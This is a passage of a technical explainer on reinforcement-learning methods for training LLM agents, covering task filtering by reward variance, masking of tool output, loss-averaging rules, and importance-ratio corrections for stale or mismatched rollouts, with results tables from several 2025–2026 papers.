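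In a direct test on Sokoban, the researchers ranked the tasks by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on each quarter. The copies trained on the two higher-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for those trained on the two lower-variance quarters.

For each batch, the improved filter selects tasks in descending order of variance until they account for a set share, such as 90%, of the batch's total variance. The table gives each method's best success rate during training, without and with the filter.

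| Method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |

MetaMathQA consists of math questions with several attempts allowed, and Countdown is a one-turn arithmetic game. The large gains are on Sokoban, and on Frozen Lake with PPO. Apparently the same filtered Sokoban setup with PPO reached 28.9% in this comparison and 23.6% in another, so small differences mean little here.

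Dr. GRPO scored 23.2% on Frozen Lake, against 70.9% for GRPO, although it was meant to correct GRPO's bias. Dr. GRPO changes the length weights as well as the difficulty weights, and its smaller advantages produce smaller steps at the same learning rate, so the gap doesn't show that weighting tasks by difficulty is essential.

Filtering also did the most harm with GRPO on Frozen Lake, where it lowered performance by 5 points in a separate run. The researchers found that the tasks there all had similar reward variances. The standard deviation of these variances across tasks was only 0.33 times their mean, compared with 1.16 to 1.29 times in the Sokoban runs where filtering helped. When the variances are that similar, the filter has little basis for choosing between tasks and discards useful data. Developers can compute this ratio from one batch before training. The researchers also varied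 how often moves on the ice went in an unintended direction. The filter's advantage disappeared once the randomness reached 80%, as one would expect if the remaining variance is mostly luck.

Wang, Gui and colleagues tested the same trade-off between tasks and runs per task on Sokoban, always with 128 episodes per iteration. With filtering, 64 tasks with two runs each reached 27.3%, 32 tasks with four runs reached 27.4%, and eight tasks with 16 runs reached 23.6%. Filtering shortened each iteration by 26% to 41%, because fewer groups entered the update. On this puzzle, which has five-turn episodes that take little compute to run, using more tasks worked at least as well as using larger groups. But for a coding agent that solves only one task in a hundred, groups of two or four runs would almost never contain a success.

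## From one advantage to a loss over tokens

A group-relative method computes one advantage per trajectory, but the optimizer needs a loss over every token the model wrote, often many thousands. A general form of that loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_i\sum_u c_{i,u}\,m_{i,u}\,\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,u}\mid y_{i,<u}).$$

Here $y_{i,u}$ is the $u$-th token of trajectory $i$, counting observation tokens. The mask $m_{i,u}$ is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if it came from the environment, and $c_{i,u}$ is a weight. If all the weights are equal, minimizing this loss follows the ordinary policy-gradient estimate. Many implementations use unequal weights, and the choice of weights affects what the agent learns. When an implementation reuses old samples, it replaces the logarithm with importance ratios and clipping, but this doesn't change the comparisons below.

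### Masking the environment's text

*What Broke & Why* (2026) sets out the usual rule, under which a tool call gets a mask of 1 and its result gets 0. The mask depends on who wrote the text, not on what it contains. For example, *R-Search* (2025) trains a model that retrieves documents and then writes out the relevant evidence. It masks out the documents but trains on the evidence, because the model generated it.

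Masked text stays in the context, so training can still change how the model responds to it.

The environment's own probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, but if the code doesn't mask the tool's text, the loss includes the *model's* probabilities for that text. It then treats the text as something the model chose. Suppose an agent runs a test that passes half the time, the episode succeeds exactly when the test passes, and the model correctly predicts a 50% chance of "passed". The advantage is +0.5 after a pass and −0.5 after a failure, and the score with respect to the logit for "passed" is also +0.5 or −0.5. Their product is 0.25 in both cases, so every update makes the model more confident that the test will pass, even though the real pass rate stays at 50%.

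Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leaving out the mask in *Search-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with three passages returned per search and a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer. Across seven datasets, the model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly with the mask and 34.3% without it. The masked version was ahead on every dataset, by 6.1 to 12.8 percentage points. The unmasked model still learned something useful, since the same base model trained without a search engine reached only 27.6%. The comparison covers one model and one algorithm, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

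Jin and colleagues also mask retrieved text in the KL penalty, and they divide their averages by the number of tokens the model wrote. If code masks the observations but divides by the full length, a trajectory with 1,000 model tokens and 9,000 observation tokens gets a tenth of its proper weight. An agent that reads long files would then learn less from each episode than one that reads short files.

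### Predicting observations as a separate task

Some researchers do train on observations, but with a supervised loss that has no advantage in it. Such a loss always raises the probability of what the environment actually returned, whether the episode succeeded or failed. *Model What Matters* (2026) writes the combined objective as

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{WM}},$$

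where $\mathcal L_{\text{WM}}$ measures how badly the model predicts observations and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The idea is that an agent able to predict the effect of a command will choose commands better.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this during the warm-up before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version to predict only the actions and another to predict both actions and observations. They then trained both versions with the same 135 steps of GRPO, masking observations as usual. The table shows each version's success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, and on the code-editing benchmark aider-polyglot, measured after GRPO.

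| Model and warm-up | Terminal-Bench, one attempt | Terminal-Bench, any of 16 attempts | aider-polyglot, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, actions only | 5.6% | 18.0% | 9.7% |
| 4B, actions and observations | 7.2% | 19.1% | 13.9% |
| 8B, actions only | 12.3% | 23.6% | 12.7% |
| 8B, actions and observations | 11.0% | 27.0% | 14.2% |

Before GRPO, the two versions scored about the same on Terminal-Bench at 4B, and the action-only version was slightly ahead at 8B. The gains after GRPO are therefore probably not due to a better starting score. However, the standard errors are between 0.4 and 1.4 points and don't include variation between training runs.

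Adding the prediction loss during GRPO itself gave less consistent results. With a weight of 0.05 and the action-only warm-up, it raised the 4B model's single-attempt score on Terminal-Bench from 5.6% to 5.9% but lowered the 8B model's from 12.3% to 9.6%. One difficulty is that much tool output, such as timestamps and process numbers, is unpredictable. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) therefore replaces the usual loss of $-\log p$ per token with $1-p$. This changes the size of the gradient on the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, so for a token with a probability of 1%, the gradient shrinks from 0.99 to about 0.01. The method also drops tokens that the model already predicts confidently.

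### Four averaging rules

Let trajectory $i$ have $T_i$ turns, with $n_{i,t}$ model-written tokens in turn $t$ and $N_i$ in total. Write $\ell_{i,t,j}$ for the advantage times the log-probability of token $j$ in that turn. Training maximizes one of these averages over a batch of $G$ trajectories:

| Averaging rule | Formula | Weight of one token |
|---|---|---|
| Per trajectory | $\frac1G\sum_i\frac1{N_i}\sum_{t,j}\ell_{i,t,j}$ | $1/(G N_i)$ |
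| Per turn, then per token | $\frac1G\sum_i\frac1{T_i}\sum_t\frac1{n_{i,t}}\sum_j\ell_{i,t,j}$ | $1/(G T_i n_{i,t})$ |
| Over all tokens in the batch | $\frac1{\sum_i N_i}\sum_{i,t,j}\ell_{i,t,j}$ | $1/\sum_i N_i$ |
| By a fixed constant $k$ | $\frac1{Gk}\sum_{i,t,j}\ell_{i,t,j}$ | $1/(Gk)$ |

Jin and colleagues average the loss per trajectory. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to play Minecraft and averages the loss over the tokens in each turn, then over the turns. A token in a 2,000-token turn therefore has a twentieth of the weight of a token in a 100-token turn of the same episode.

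In the February 29 example, the successful Run A took 5 turns and each failed run took 12. If every turn contains 200 tokens, averaging per trajectory or per turn gives each turn of Run A a weight of 1/20 and each turn of a failed run a weight of 1/48, so a turn of Run A counts 2.4 times as much. The other two rules give every turn the same weight.

The divisor matters because episode length depends on the agent's actions. Leave aside the division by the standard deviation, and let $b$ be a fixed baseline. Averaging per trajectory then multiplies each trajectory's score by $(R-b)/N$, so by the log-derivative identity it follows the gradient of

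$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{R(\tau)-b}{N(\tau)}\right]$$

instead of the expected return. With $b=0.25$ and length counted in turns, a success is worth 0.15 after 5 turns and 0.075 after 10. A failure is worth −0.125 after 2 turns and only −0.021 after 12. The rule thus favors quick successes and slow failures. An agent that can't solve a task gains by carrying on until the limit, even though its true return is zero either way.

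Dividing by a constant removes this incentive and only rescales the policy gradient. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives tokens the same relative weights, but makes the step per token smaller when the batch contains long episodes.

Equal token weights let long episodes dominate the loss. The failed runs in the example contain 36 of the 41 turns, so they get 88% of the weight. To prevent this in a customer-service agent, *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren et al., 2026) averages over tokens, then conversations, then groups. It needs the average over groups because it runs some tasks 5 times and others 16 times. This method limits how much any one conversation can contribute, but it has the bias toward slow failures.

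A few episodes can also dominate for reasons other than length. Zhang, Ren and colleagues found sequences with gradients far larger than their length and advantage would explain. They dropped the worst 1.5% of sequences, which would otherwise have made up an average of 37% of the summed squared gradient norms in an update.

### The AsyncWebRL experiment

*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the divisor affects web agents. The agents were two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads screenshots. The Thinking version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version does not. Both versions trained in WebGym, a collection of about 290,000 tasks on real websites, with a limit of 10, 20 or 30 turns depending on the task's difficulty. GPT-4o judged whether each episode succeeded. The test set had 1,167 tasks on websites that did not appear in training.

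At the start of training, failures averaged 12.5 turns and successes 5.1. Many failures were long because the agent ran out of turns, not because it made an obvious mistake. The standard loss divided each trajectory's summed token terms by its number of turns, which gave a token in an average success about 2.4 times the weight of one in an average failure. Bai and colleagues replaced the turn count with a constant, $k=10$. Between 30% and 40% of the training episodes succeeded at first, so the average length was also about 10 turns. The change therefore shifted weight between episodes but kept the overall size of the loss about the same.

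Test reward was about the same with either divisor throughout training, for both models. Episodes and the text written at each turn were shorter with the constant divisor. With the turn-count divisor, the text per turn grew by about a third, to around 240 tokens.

The second effect came from the agent's format. At every turn the agent writes a memory, which is a list of labeled facts. Its instructions only allow it to add entries, so more turns make both the memory and the output longer. With the turn-count divisor, the Instruct agent also filled its memory with generic labels such as "current_step". Only 7% of its trajectories ended with the same set of labels they started with, compared with 65% with the constant divisor.

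Training took fewer resources when episodes were shorter. Bai and colleagues compared the first 20 and last 20 training steps within each run, so that hardware differences wouldn't affect the result.

| Reduction in time per training step | Turn-count divisor | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient computation only | 3–5% | 11–15% |
| Total, including rollouts | 4–5% | 18–19% |

The paper's conclusion gives a 1.80-fold speedup per step from this change, which doesn't match these figures because a 19% reduction is about a 1.23-fold speedup.

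The paper's headline results have causes other than the constant divisor. The complete system reached 45.4% on the test set with the Instruct model, compared with 42.9% for the earlier WebGym system, but the two systems also differ in their training objective. Throughput increased 2.4 to 2.9 times because the system overlaps rollouts with updates and handles screenshots more efficiently. The system also includes a separate correction for old samples. According to the introduction, the constant divisor produces the largest gains on harder tasks, but test reward was nearly equal in the direct comparison.

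The supporting experiments vary in strength. Doubling the turn limits made the memory grow faster under the turn-count divisor, as the explanation predicts. Telling the agent to compress its memory did not bring the rate of edits back to that of the untrained model. Bai and colleagues also cite RAFT++, which uses the same divisor but learns only from successes, and under which the memory also grew somewhat. This is weak support because, without failures in the loss, the divisor just gives long successes less weight, which should favor short episodes.

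Every result comes from one training run per setting. Bai and colleagues argue that this is enough because earlier WebGym runs converged to similar test performance. Sampling error on 1,167 tasks is about 1.5 percentage points per run, so settings that scored "about the same" could still differ slightly in either direction. The shortening is more convincing, because it appeared in both models and follows from the formula.

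### One long sequence or one per turn

Training code must also define what counts as a sequence. The simplest option is to concatenate the whole trajectory and process it once. Each output then follows the task and all earlier turns, and the mask removes the observations from the loss.

This is correct only if the model received exactly that text when it acted, and many agents don't. Some prompts include only the last few turns, and many reasoning models discard the reasoning from earlier turns. The Thinking model in AsyncWebRL, for instance, receives its previous response without the reasoning. Concatenation would put the reasoning back, so the code would compute the probability of each output given a history that the policy never received.

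The alternative is to store each model call as its own sequence, with the exact prompt and the response. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for an agent that operates phone apps. Each training sequence contains the task, the current screen, the responses from a fixed number of recent turns, and the new response. The code labels every turn with its trajectory, computes advantages across whole trajectories, and gives each turn its trajectory's advantage. The sequences stay short however long the episode is, and training still optimizes for success on the whole task.

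If the code ignored the labels and averaged returns over all 41 turns in the four-run example, as if each turn were a separate run, the baseline would be 5/41, or 0.12, instead of 0.25. Splitting runs into turns can also unintentionally change the averaging rule. A 12-turn run becomes 12 training examples and a 5-turn run becomes 5, so a plain average over examples gives the longer run 2.4 times the total weight of the shorter one.

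Separate sequences can also take a lot of compute when the history isn't shortened, because each prompt repeats most of the one before. If every turn adds one unit of text, 15 separate calls contain 120 units in total, while the concatenated trajectory contains 15. In Zhang, Ren and colleagues' work, conversations of about 15 calls came to between 107,000 and 120,000 tokens when the calls were processed separately.

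Prefix-tree packing processes text shared between calls only once. The last call's prompt forms the trunk, and each call becomes a branch attached where its own prompt first differs from the trunk. The branch holds the rest of that prompt and the model's full response, including any reasoning that later prompts leave out. An attention mask lets tokens in a branch attend only to that branch and to the trunk before its attachment point. A reply can thus appear both in a branch, as text to train on, and in the trunk, as context for later calls.

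The packed sequences averaged 16,500 tokens, about a seventh of the original number. In a test at 32-bit precision, token log-probabilities from packed and separate processing agreed to within 0.00001. Packing therefore reduces computation without changing the update. Shortening the history also reduces computation, but it changes the information available to the agent when it acts.

### Giving commands more weight than reasoning

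Even with equal weights for all tokens, most of the loss falls on reasoning. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, found that the commands sent to the environment made up only 2.6% to 15.3% of the model's output across four tasks. Their method, ActFocus, keeps the trajectory's advantages but changes the token weights:

$$w_u=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{for reasoning,}\\[2pt] 1+\beta\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{E_u-\mu_E}{\sigma_E}\right) & \text{for commands.}\end{cases}$$

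The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of reasoning. $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the sigmoid, and $E_u$ is the energy, which the code computes from a frozen copy of the model. $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of the energy over all command tokens in the batch. The loss divides by the sum of the weights. In Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model, commands are 3.9% of the output. Setting $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0$ raises their share of the total weight to about 29%.

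He, Zhu and colleagues justify the rule with a correlation. In Sokoban, the average energy of command tokens had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the variance of rewards in a group, while the energy of reasoning tokens had almost none. This links uncertain commands to tasks with mixed results but doesn't show that the commands caused those results. Energy is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. It is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing the probabilities.

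Theory also suggests that the rule would do harm. Suppose the model writes "I should push left" half the time and then issues the matching command with 99% probability. The model makes its choice mainly in the reasoning, where the score has a size of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the command. Reducing the weight on reasoning to a tenth would remove most of the gradient for that choice.

The experiments nevertheless favored ActFocus. The table shows success rates at the end of training with PPO.

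| Task and model size | Equal weights | ActFocus |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 26.2% | 37.5% |
| Sokoban, 0.5B | 12.5% | 34.0% |
| Frozen Lake, 3B | 16.6% | 27.0% |
| Frozen Lake, 0.5B | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| Sudoku (4×4), 1.5B | 81.2% | 95.7% |
| Sudoku (4×4), 0.5B | 16.2% | 81.4% |
| WebShop, correct product, 3B | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| WebShop, correct product, 1.5B | 9.8% | 26.6% |

With GRPO, the average gain at the end of training was larger, at 34.6 points. Much of this gain came from more stable training, because runs with equal weights often reached a good success rate and then lost it.

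Tests on WebShop with the 3B model help separate the effects of the rule's two parts. Without the energy term ($\beta=0$), success was 29.7%, so lowering the weight on reasoning accounts for about half of the gain over equal weights. Success rose to 39.8% at $\beta=1$ but fell to 25.4% at $\beta=2$. Replacing energy with entropy gave 30.9%, hardly better than leaving the term out.

The model still needed some training on its reasoning. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.1 in Sokoban and 0.3 in WebShop, and the WebShop run eventually collapsed with $\alpha=0$. He, Zhu and colleagues suggest that shopping requires the model to keep improving how it rewrites queries and compares products. These tasks are all small, and none involves the long investigations that a coding agent carries out.

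With GRPO, ActFocus changes the size of each token's update but never its direction. In Run C, it would strengthen the penalty on the wrong edit at turn 4 and on the three useful commands before it.

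## Importance ratios for long and outdated trajectories

The policy gradient is an average over trajectories from the current policy, but agent training often uses trajectories from a slightly different one. Importance ratios correct for this by weighting each output by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it.

### Where the difference comes from

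One cause of outdated trajectories is taking several optimizer steps on the same batch. Golubev and colleagues took two to eight steps per batch, and only the first step started from the policy that had generated the data.

Asynchronous training also separates the two policies, because rollouts continue during updates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes two versions. In the one-step version, the inference machines generate the next batch while the trainer learns from the last one, and then wait, so no trajectory is more than one update old. However, the machines sit idle until the longest episodes finish. The team therefore used the second version, which has no waiting, to train its experts on agent tasks. When new weights arrive, the system interrupts each running episode at the current model call, keeps its sandbox and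 tool sessions open, and resumes under the new policy, so one trajectory can contain turns from several policies.

The probabilities can differ even when the weights are identical, because most systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the mismatch to differences in numerical precision, the order of additions and low-level code. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can route a token to different ones. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a related problem in a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The model's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions, and when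 the selection code was not deterministic, performance fell drastically after a few training steps. A slower deterministic operator solved the problem.

### The exact correction

Let $\pi_{\text{roll}}$ be the policy that generated the data and $p_{\text{roll}}(\tau)$ the probability of a trajectory under it. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{roll}}$ turns the objective into an average over the old data:

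$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_{\text{roll}}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{roll}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_{\text{roll}}}\big[w(\tau)\,R(\tau)\big].$$

The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. What remains is a product over the $N$ tokens that the model wrote:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{u=1}^{N}\rho_u,\qquad \rho_u=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid y_{<u})}{\pi_{\text{roll}}(y_u\mid y_{<u})}.$$

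The log-derivative identity gives the gradient as $\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_{\text{roll}}}[w(\tau)R(\tau)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)]$. This is exact however much the old and new policies differ, as long as the old policy assigns nonzero probability to every trajectory the new one can generate. Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens break this condition, and *K2-Horizon* did not use them.

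A trajectory's weight $w$ is the product of its per-token ratios, so small deviations from 1 compound over a long trajectory. Over 10,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.001 at every token multiplies to about 22,000, and a ratio of 0.999 to 0.000045. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, and their average under the old policy is exactly 1. But if the ratio at each of $N$ tokens has variance $v$, the average of $w^2$ is $(1+v)^N$. With a standard deviation of 3% per token and 10,000 tokens, that is about 8,000, so roughly 8,000 old trajectories are as useful as one fresh one. A typical trajectory then has a weight near 0.01, and a few have enormous weights.

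Practical methods accept some bias to avoid this. The table shows the weight each method would give a token in an episode of 50 turns of 200 tokens, before any clipping.

| Correction | Weight | Every token has a ratio of 1.001 | One token has a ratio of 50, the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Product over the trajectory | 22,000 | 50 on every token |
| Token ratio | $\rho_u$ | 1.001 | 50 on that token |
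| Truncated token ratio | $\min(\rho_u,2)$ | 1.001 | 2 on that token |
| GSPO | (Product over the trajectory)$^{1/N}$ | 1.001 | 1.0004 on every token |
| Turn ratio | Product over the turn | 1.22 | 50 on that turn |
| Normalized turn ratio | (Product over the turn)$^{1/n_t}$ | 1.001 | 1.02 on that turn |

### Token ratios with clipping

PPO and GRPO normally weight each token by its own ratio and clip the result. For each token, training maximizes

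$$\min\big(\rho_u\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping therefore acts only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors. It doesn't limit ratios that move in the opposite direction, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 keeps its full weight of 50 unless the code adds another limit.

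A token ratio corrects for the change in a token's probability given its history, but not for changes in the probability of reaching that history or in how the episode continues afterwards. The two-turn example shows the effect of ignoring how the episode continues. Suppose the old policy got each turn right half the time, and the new one has improved to 80% on the second turn only. The correct derivative for $\theta_1$ is now $0.25\times0.8=0.2$. The first turn's ratio is 1, so the old data with token ratios still gives 0.125. Multiplying by the second turn's ratio, which is $0.8/0.5=1.6$ when that turn is right, gives the correct value of 0.2.

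*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes token ratios and the full product as two ends of a spectrum, with token ratios having low variance but some bias. It proposes multiplying the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. This corrects for the history, but if the only reward comes at the end, the return still reflects how the old policy finished the episode. The cumulative ratio is also almost as unstable as the full product near the end of a long episode.

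### GSPO: one ratio for the whole sequence

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced the token ratios with a single ratio per reply, which they also used for clipping. The method is known as GSPO, and its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(\theta)=\Big(\prod_{u=1}^{N}\rho_u\Big)^{1/N}.$$

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual argument for this choice, that a reward for the whole sequence calls for a ratio over the whole sequence. But this argument supports the full product of token ratios, which the exponent $1/N$ greatly changes. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two replies of very different lengths get the same weight if their average log-ratio is the same. GSPO therefore corrects less as sequences get longer. With a ratio of 1.001 per token, the exact weight is 1.105 for a 100-token reply and about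 22,000 for a 10,000-token reply, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001.

GSPO's benefit may come from clipping, which leaves out replies whose sequence ratio has drifted too far from 1, rather than from the importance correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two GSPO-style runs on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter model. One multiplied the gradient by the sequence ratio, and the other used the ratio only to decide which replies to clip. Their learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls this result preliminary, and the comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

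Clipping by sequence is coarse for agents. If a 12-turn run exceeds the limit, clipping removes all of its turns from the update, including those whose probabilities have hardly changed. The clipping range also has to be far narrower than 20%, because a ratio averaged over thousands of tokens stays close to 1. The gradient that *HISPO* (2026) derives for GSPO divides the sum of each sequence's token terms by the sequence's length, so applying GSPO to whole trajectories brings back the bias toward slow failures.

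### One ratio per turn

A turn is a natural compromise between a single token and a whole trajectory, since the environment responds to each turn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, apply PPO's clipping to the plain product of the token ratios within a turn. They argue that clipping single tokens breaks up an output whose tokens depend on one another. However, long outputs reach the clipping limit sooner. A 2,000-token output hits a 20% limit when its tokens have become only 0.009% more probable on average.

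Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, instead use the geometric mean of the token ratios within each turn. They started from a failed PPO run in which Qwen2.5-7B was being trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Shortly before the collapse, at steps 243 and 247, the ratios varied widely on tokens that only served the output format. From about step 250, the model increasingly broke the format, its tool calls failed, and the gradient exploded.

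With turn ratios, the gradient was smaller by several orders of magnitude because, as the table shows, one extreme token barely moves the average for its turn. Performance still dropped sharply whenever the gradient spiked. Li and colleagues therefore also compute the part of the gradient that clipping removes and, if its norm is greater than 1, divide the whole update by that norm. This produces smaller steps for batches with many badly outdated tokens.

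On a medical question-answering task, PPO with turn ratios and rescaling reached an average accuracy of 53.9% over five benchmarks after one epoch, compared with 55.3% for GRPO with rescaling alone and 51.6% for GSPO. The GRPO run used ordinary token ratios, so rescaling may matter more than the unit used for the ratios. In separate search experiments, averaged over three runs, GSPO was more stable than GRPO but still got worse late in training.

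The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* uses the same geometric mean to train a phone agent. Its training code applies GSPO but treats each turn as a separate sequence, so each ratio covers only one turn.

### Truncation and the mismatch between programs

Yu and colleagues separate the numerical mismatch from the effect of training. If $p$ is the training program's probability for a token and $q$ is the inference program's, both computed with the old weights, the mismatch ratio is $k=p/q$. It multiplies PPO's usual ratio, which then measures only the change in weights since the rollout. Truncated importance sampling replaces $k$ with $\min(k,C)$ for a fixed cap $C$. IcePop keeps $k$ if it lies within a fixed range and otherwise sets it to zero.

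Some limit is necessary. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, rare but sharp disagreements raised Yu and colleagues' bound on the gradient noise to more than twenty times its value without any correction. But a fixed cap does not treat all tokens alike. The ratio satisfies

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{d},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If $e^d=3$, a token with $p=0.1$ has a ratio of 2.8, while one with $p=0.99$ has a ratio of only 1.02. A cap of 2 therefore catches the uncertain token and ignores an equally large disagreement on the confident one. Uncertain tokens are often the ones where the policy makes a real choice.

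Yu and colleagues measured $d$ and found that its distribution hardly depends on the model's confidence. They therefore use a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which corresponds to the same limit on $d$ for every token. With $\lambda=2$, the cap is 2.8 for the uncertain token and 1.02 for the confident one. The method had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they tested, but they did not test it on agents. The cap also needs a minimum width, because for very confident tokens it is otherwise tighter than the precision of the stored probabilities. Without that minimum, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

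*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests truncating extreme token ratios and then rejecting whole sequences with a large accumulated mismatch. It combines the two because one extreme token can do harm in a sequence that looks normal on average, and many small disagreements can add up without any single token standing out. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found in its experiments that such corrections sometimes only postponed a collapse, and it proposes a learning-rate schedule instead.

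### Separating staleness from the current update

In asynchronous training, a single ratio combines how far the policy had moved before the update began with how far the update itself has moved it. If a token from a successful run already has a ratio of 1.25 when the trainer receives it, PPO with a 20% limit clips it immediately, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

Decoupled PPO, which Bai and colleagues adopted for their web agents from a 2021 paper by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, splits the ratio. Let $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ be the policy at the start of the current update:

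$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{roll}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{roll}}}}_{\text{staleness}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}}_{\text{current update}}.$$

Clipping applies only to the second factor, and the first remains as a weight. The token in the example now has a weight of 1.25, and the update can raise its probability by another 20% before clipping takes effect.

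In a direct comparison, the run with a single ratio clipped about twice as many tokens at the start, and its training reward rose much more slowly. The difference is notable because tokens were only about 1.5 updates behind on average and at most two. Bai and colleagues ran each setting once and reported training reward.

The decoupled form does not limit the staleness factor, so very old data can still produce extreme weights. It also requires the probabilities under $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. If the trainer takes only one optimizer step per batch, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ when it computes the gradient, so clipping never applies and only the staleness factor remains.

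### Three recipes from 2026

The technical reports on three large models describe their asynchronous agent training in some detail. All three use token ratios.

| | *GLM-5* | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token weight | $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{roll}}$, or zero outside a fixed range | Same as GLM-5 | $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{roll}}$, capped at 2.0 |
| Old data | Drops a trajectory if its oldest part is too old | Masks old tokens; drops the trajectory if too few are fresh | Drops a trajectory if any token is more than 5 versions old |
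| Advantage | Return minus group mean | Group-relative; formula not given | Return minus group mean, divided by the standard deviation |

GLM-5's inference servers may receive several model updates during one episode. To compute the old probabilities in the training program, the team would have had to keep a copy of every version of the model, which it considered impractical. Instead, it records each token's probability when the token is sampled and divides the current policy's probability by that value. This single ratio combines the effects of staleness, the current update and the numerical mismatch between the inference servers and the training program.

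GLM-5's mask then removes every token whose ratio is outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage. If the range ends at 1.2 and a token in a failed run has a ratio of 1.3, the mask drops that token, whereas PPO would still push its probability down. GLM-5's earlier training on single-reply reasoning instead used IcePop for the mismatch, ordinary clipping for the update, and advantages divided by the standard deviation.

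A token ratio is meaningful only if both probabilities refer to the same token. If a system stores a rollout as text and tokenizes it again for training, the token boundaries can change. GLM-5's training system therefore passes on the exact token IDs that the model sampled, as does Solar Open 2. The GLM-5 team calls this token-in-token-out and considers it critical for asynchronous training.

Upstage says it uses token ratios instead of GSPO in Solar Open 2 because the tokens of one trajectory can come from different versions of the policy and so need separate corrections. To avoid discarding a long trajectory because of a few old tokens, the system keeps it if enough of it is fresh and masks only the outdated beginning. This saves compute-intensive rollouts, but in the longest episodes the early turns, in which a coding agent decides where to look, may never enter the loss.

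K2-Horizon takes one optimizer step per batch and multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by the capped importance ratio. The cap never removes a token from the gradient, however far its probability has moved. To keep long episodes from dominating, K2-Horizon divides each trajectory's loss by the number of tokens the model wrote in it. Bai and colleagues removed this kind of length weighting.

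Its treatment of crashes is unusually strict. If any run in a group fails because of the infrastructure, it discards the whole group. Crashes are more common in long episodes, so the surviving runs would give a biased baseline. Large groups are more likely to be discarded. The tool-use expert trained with 128 runs per task, so if each run had an independent 2% chance of crashing, only about 8% of groups would survive.

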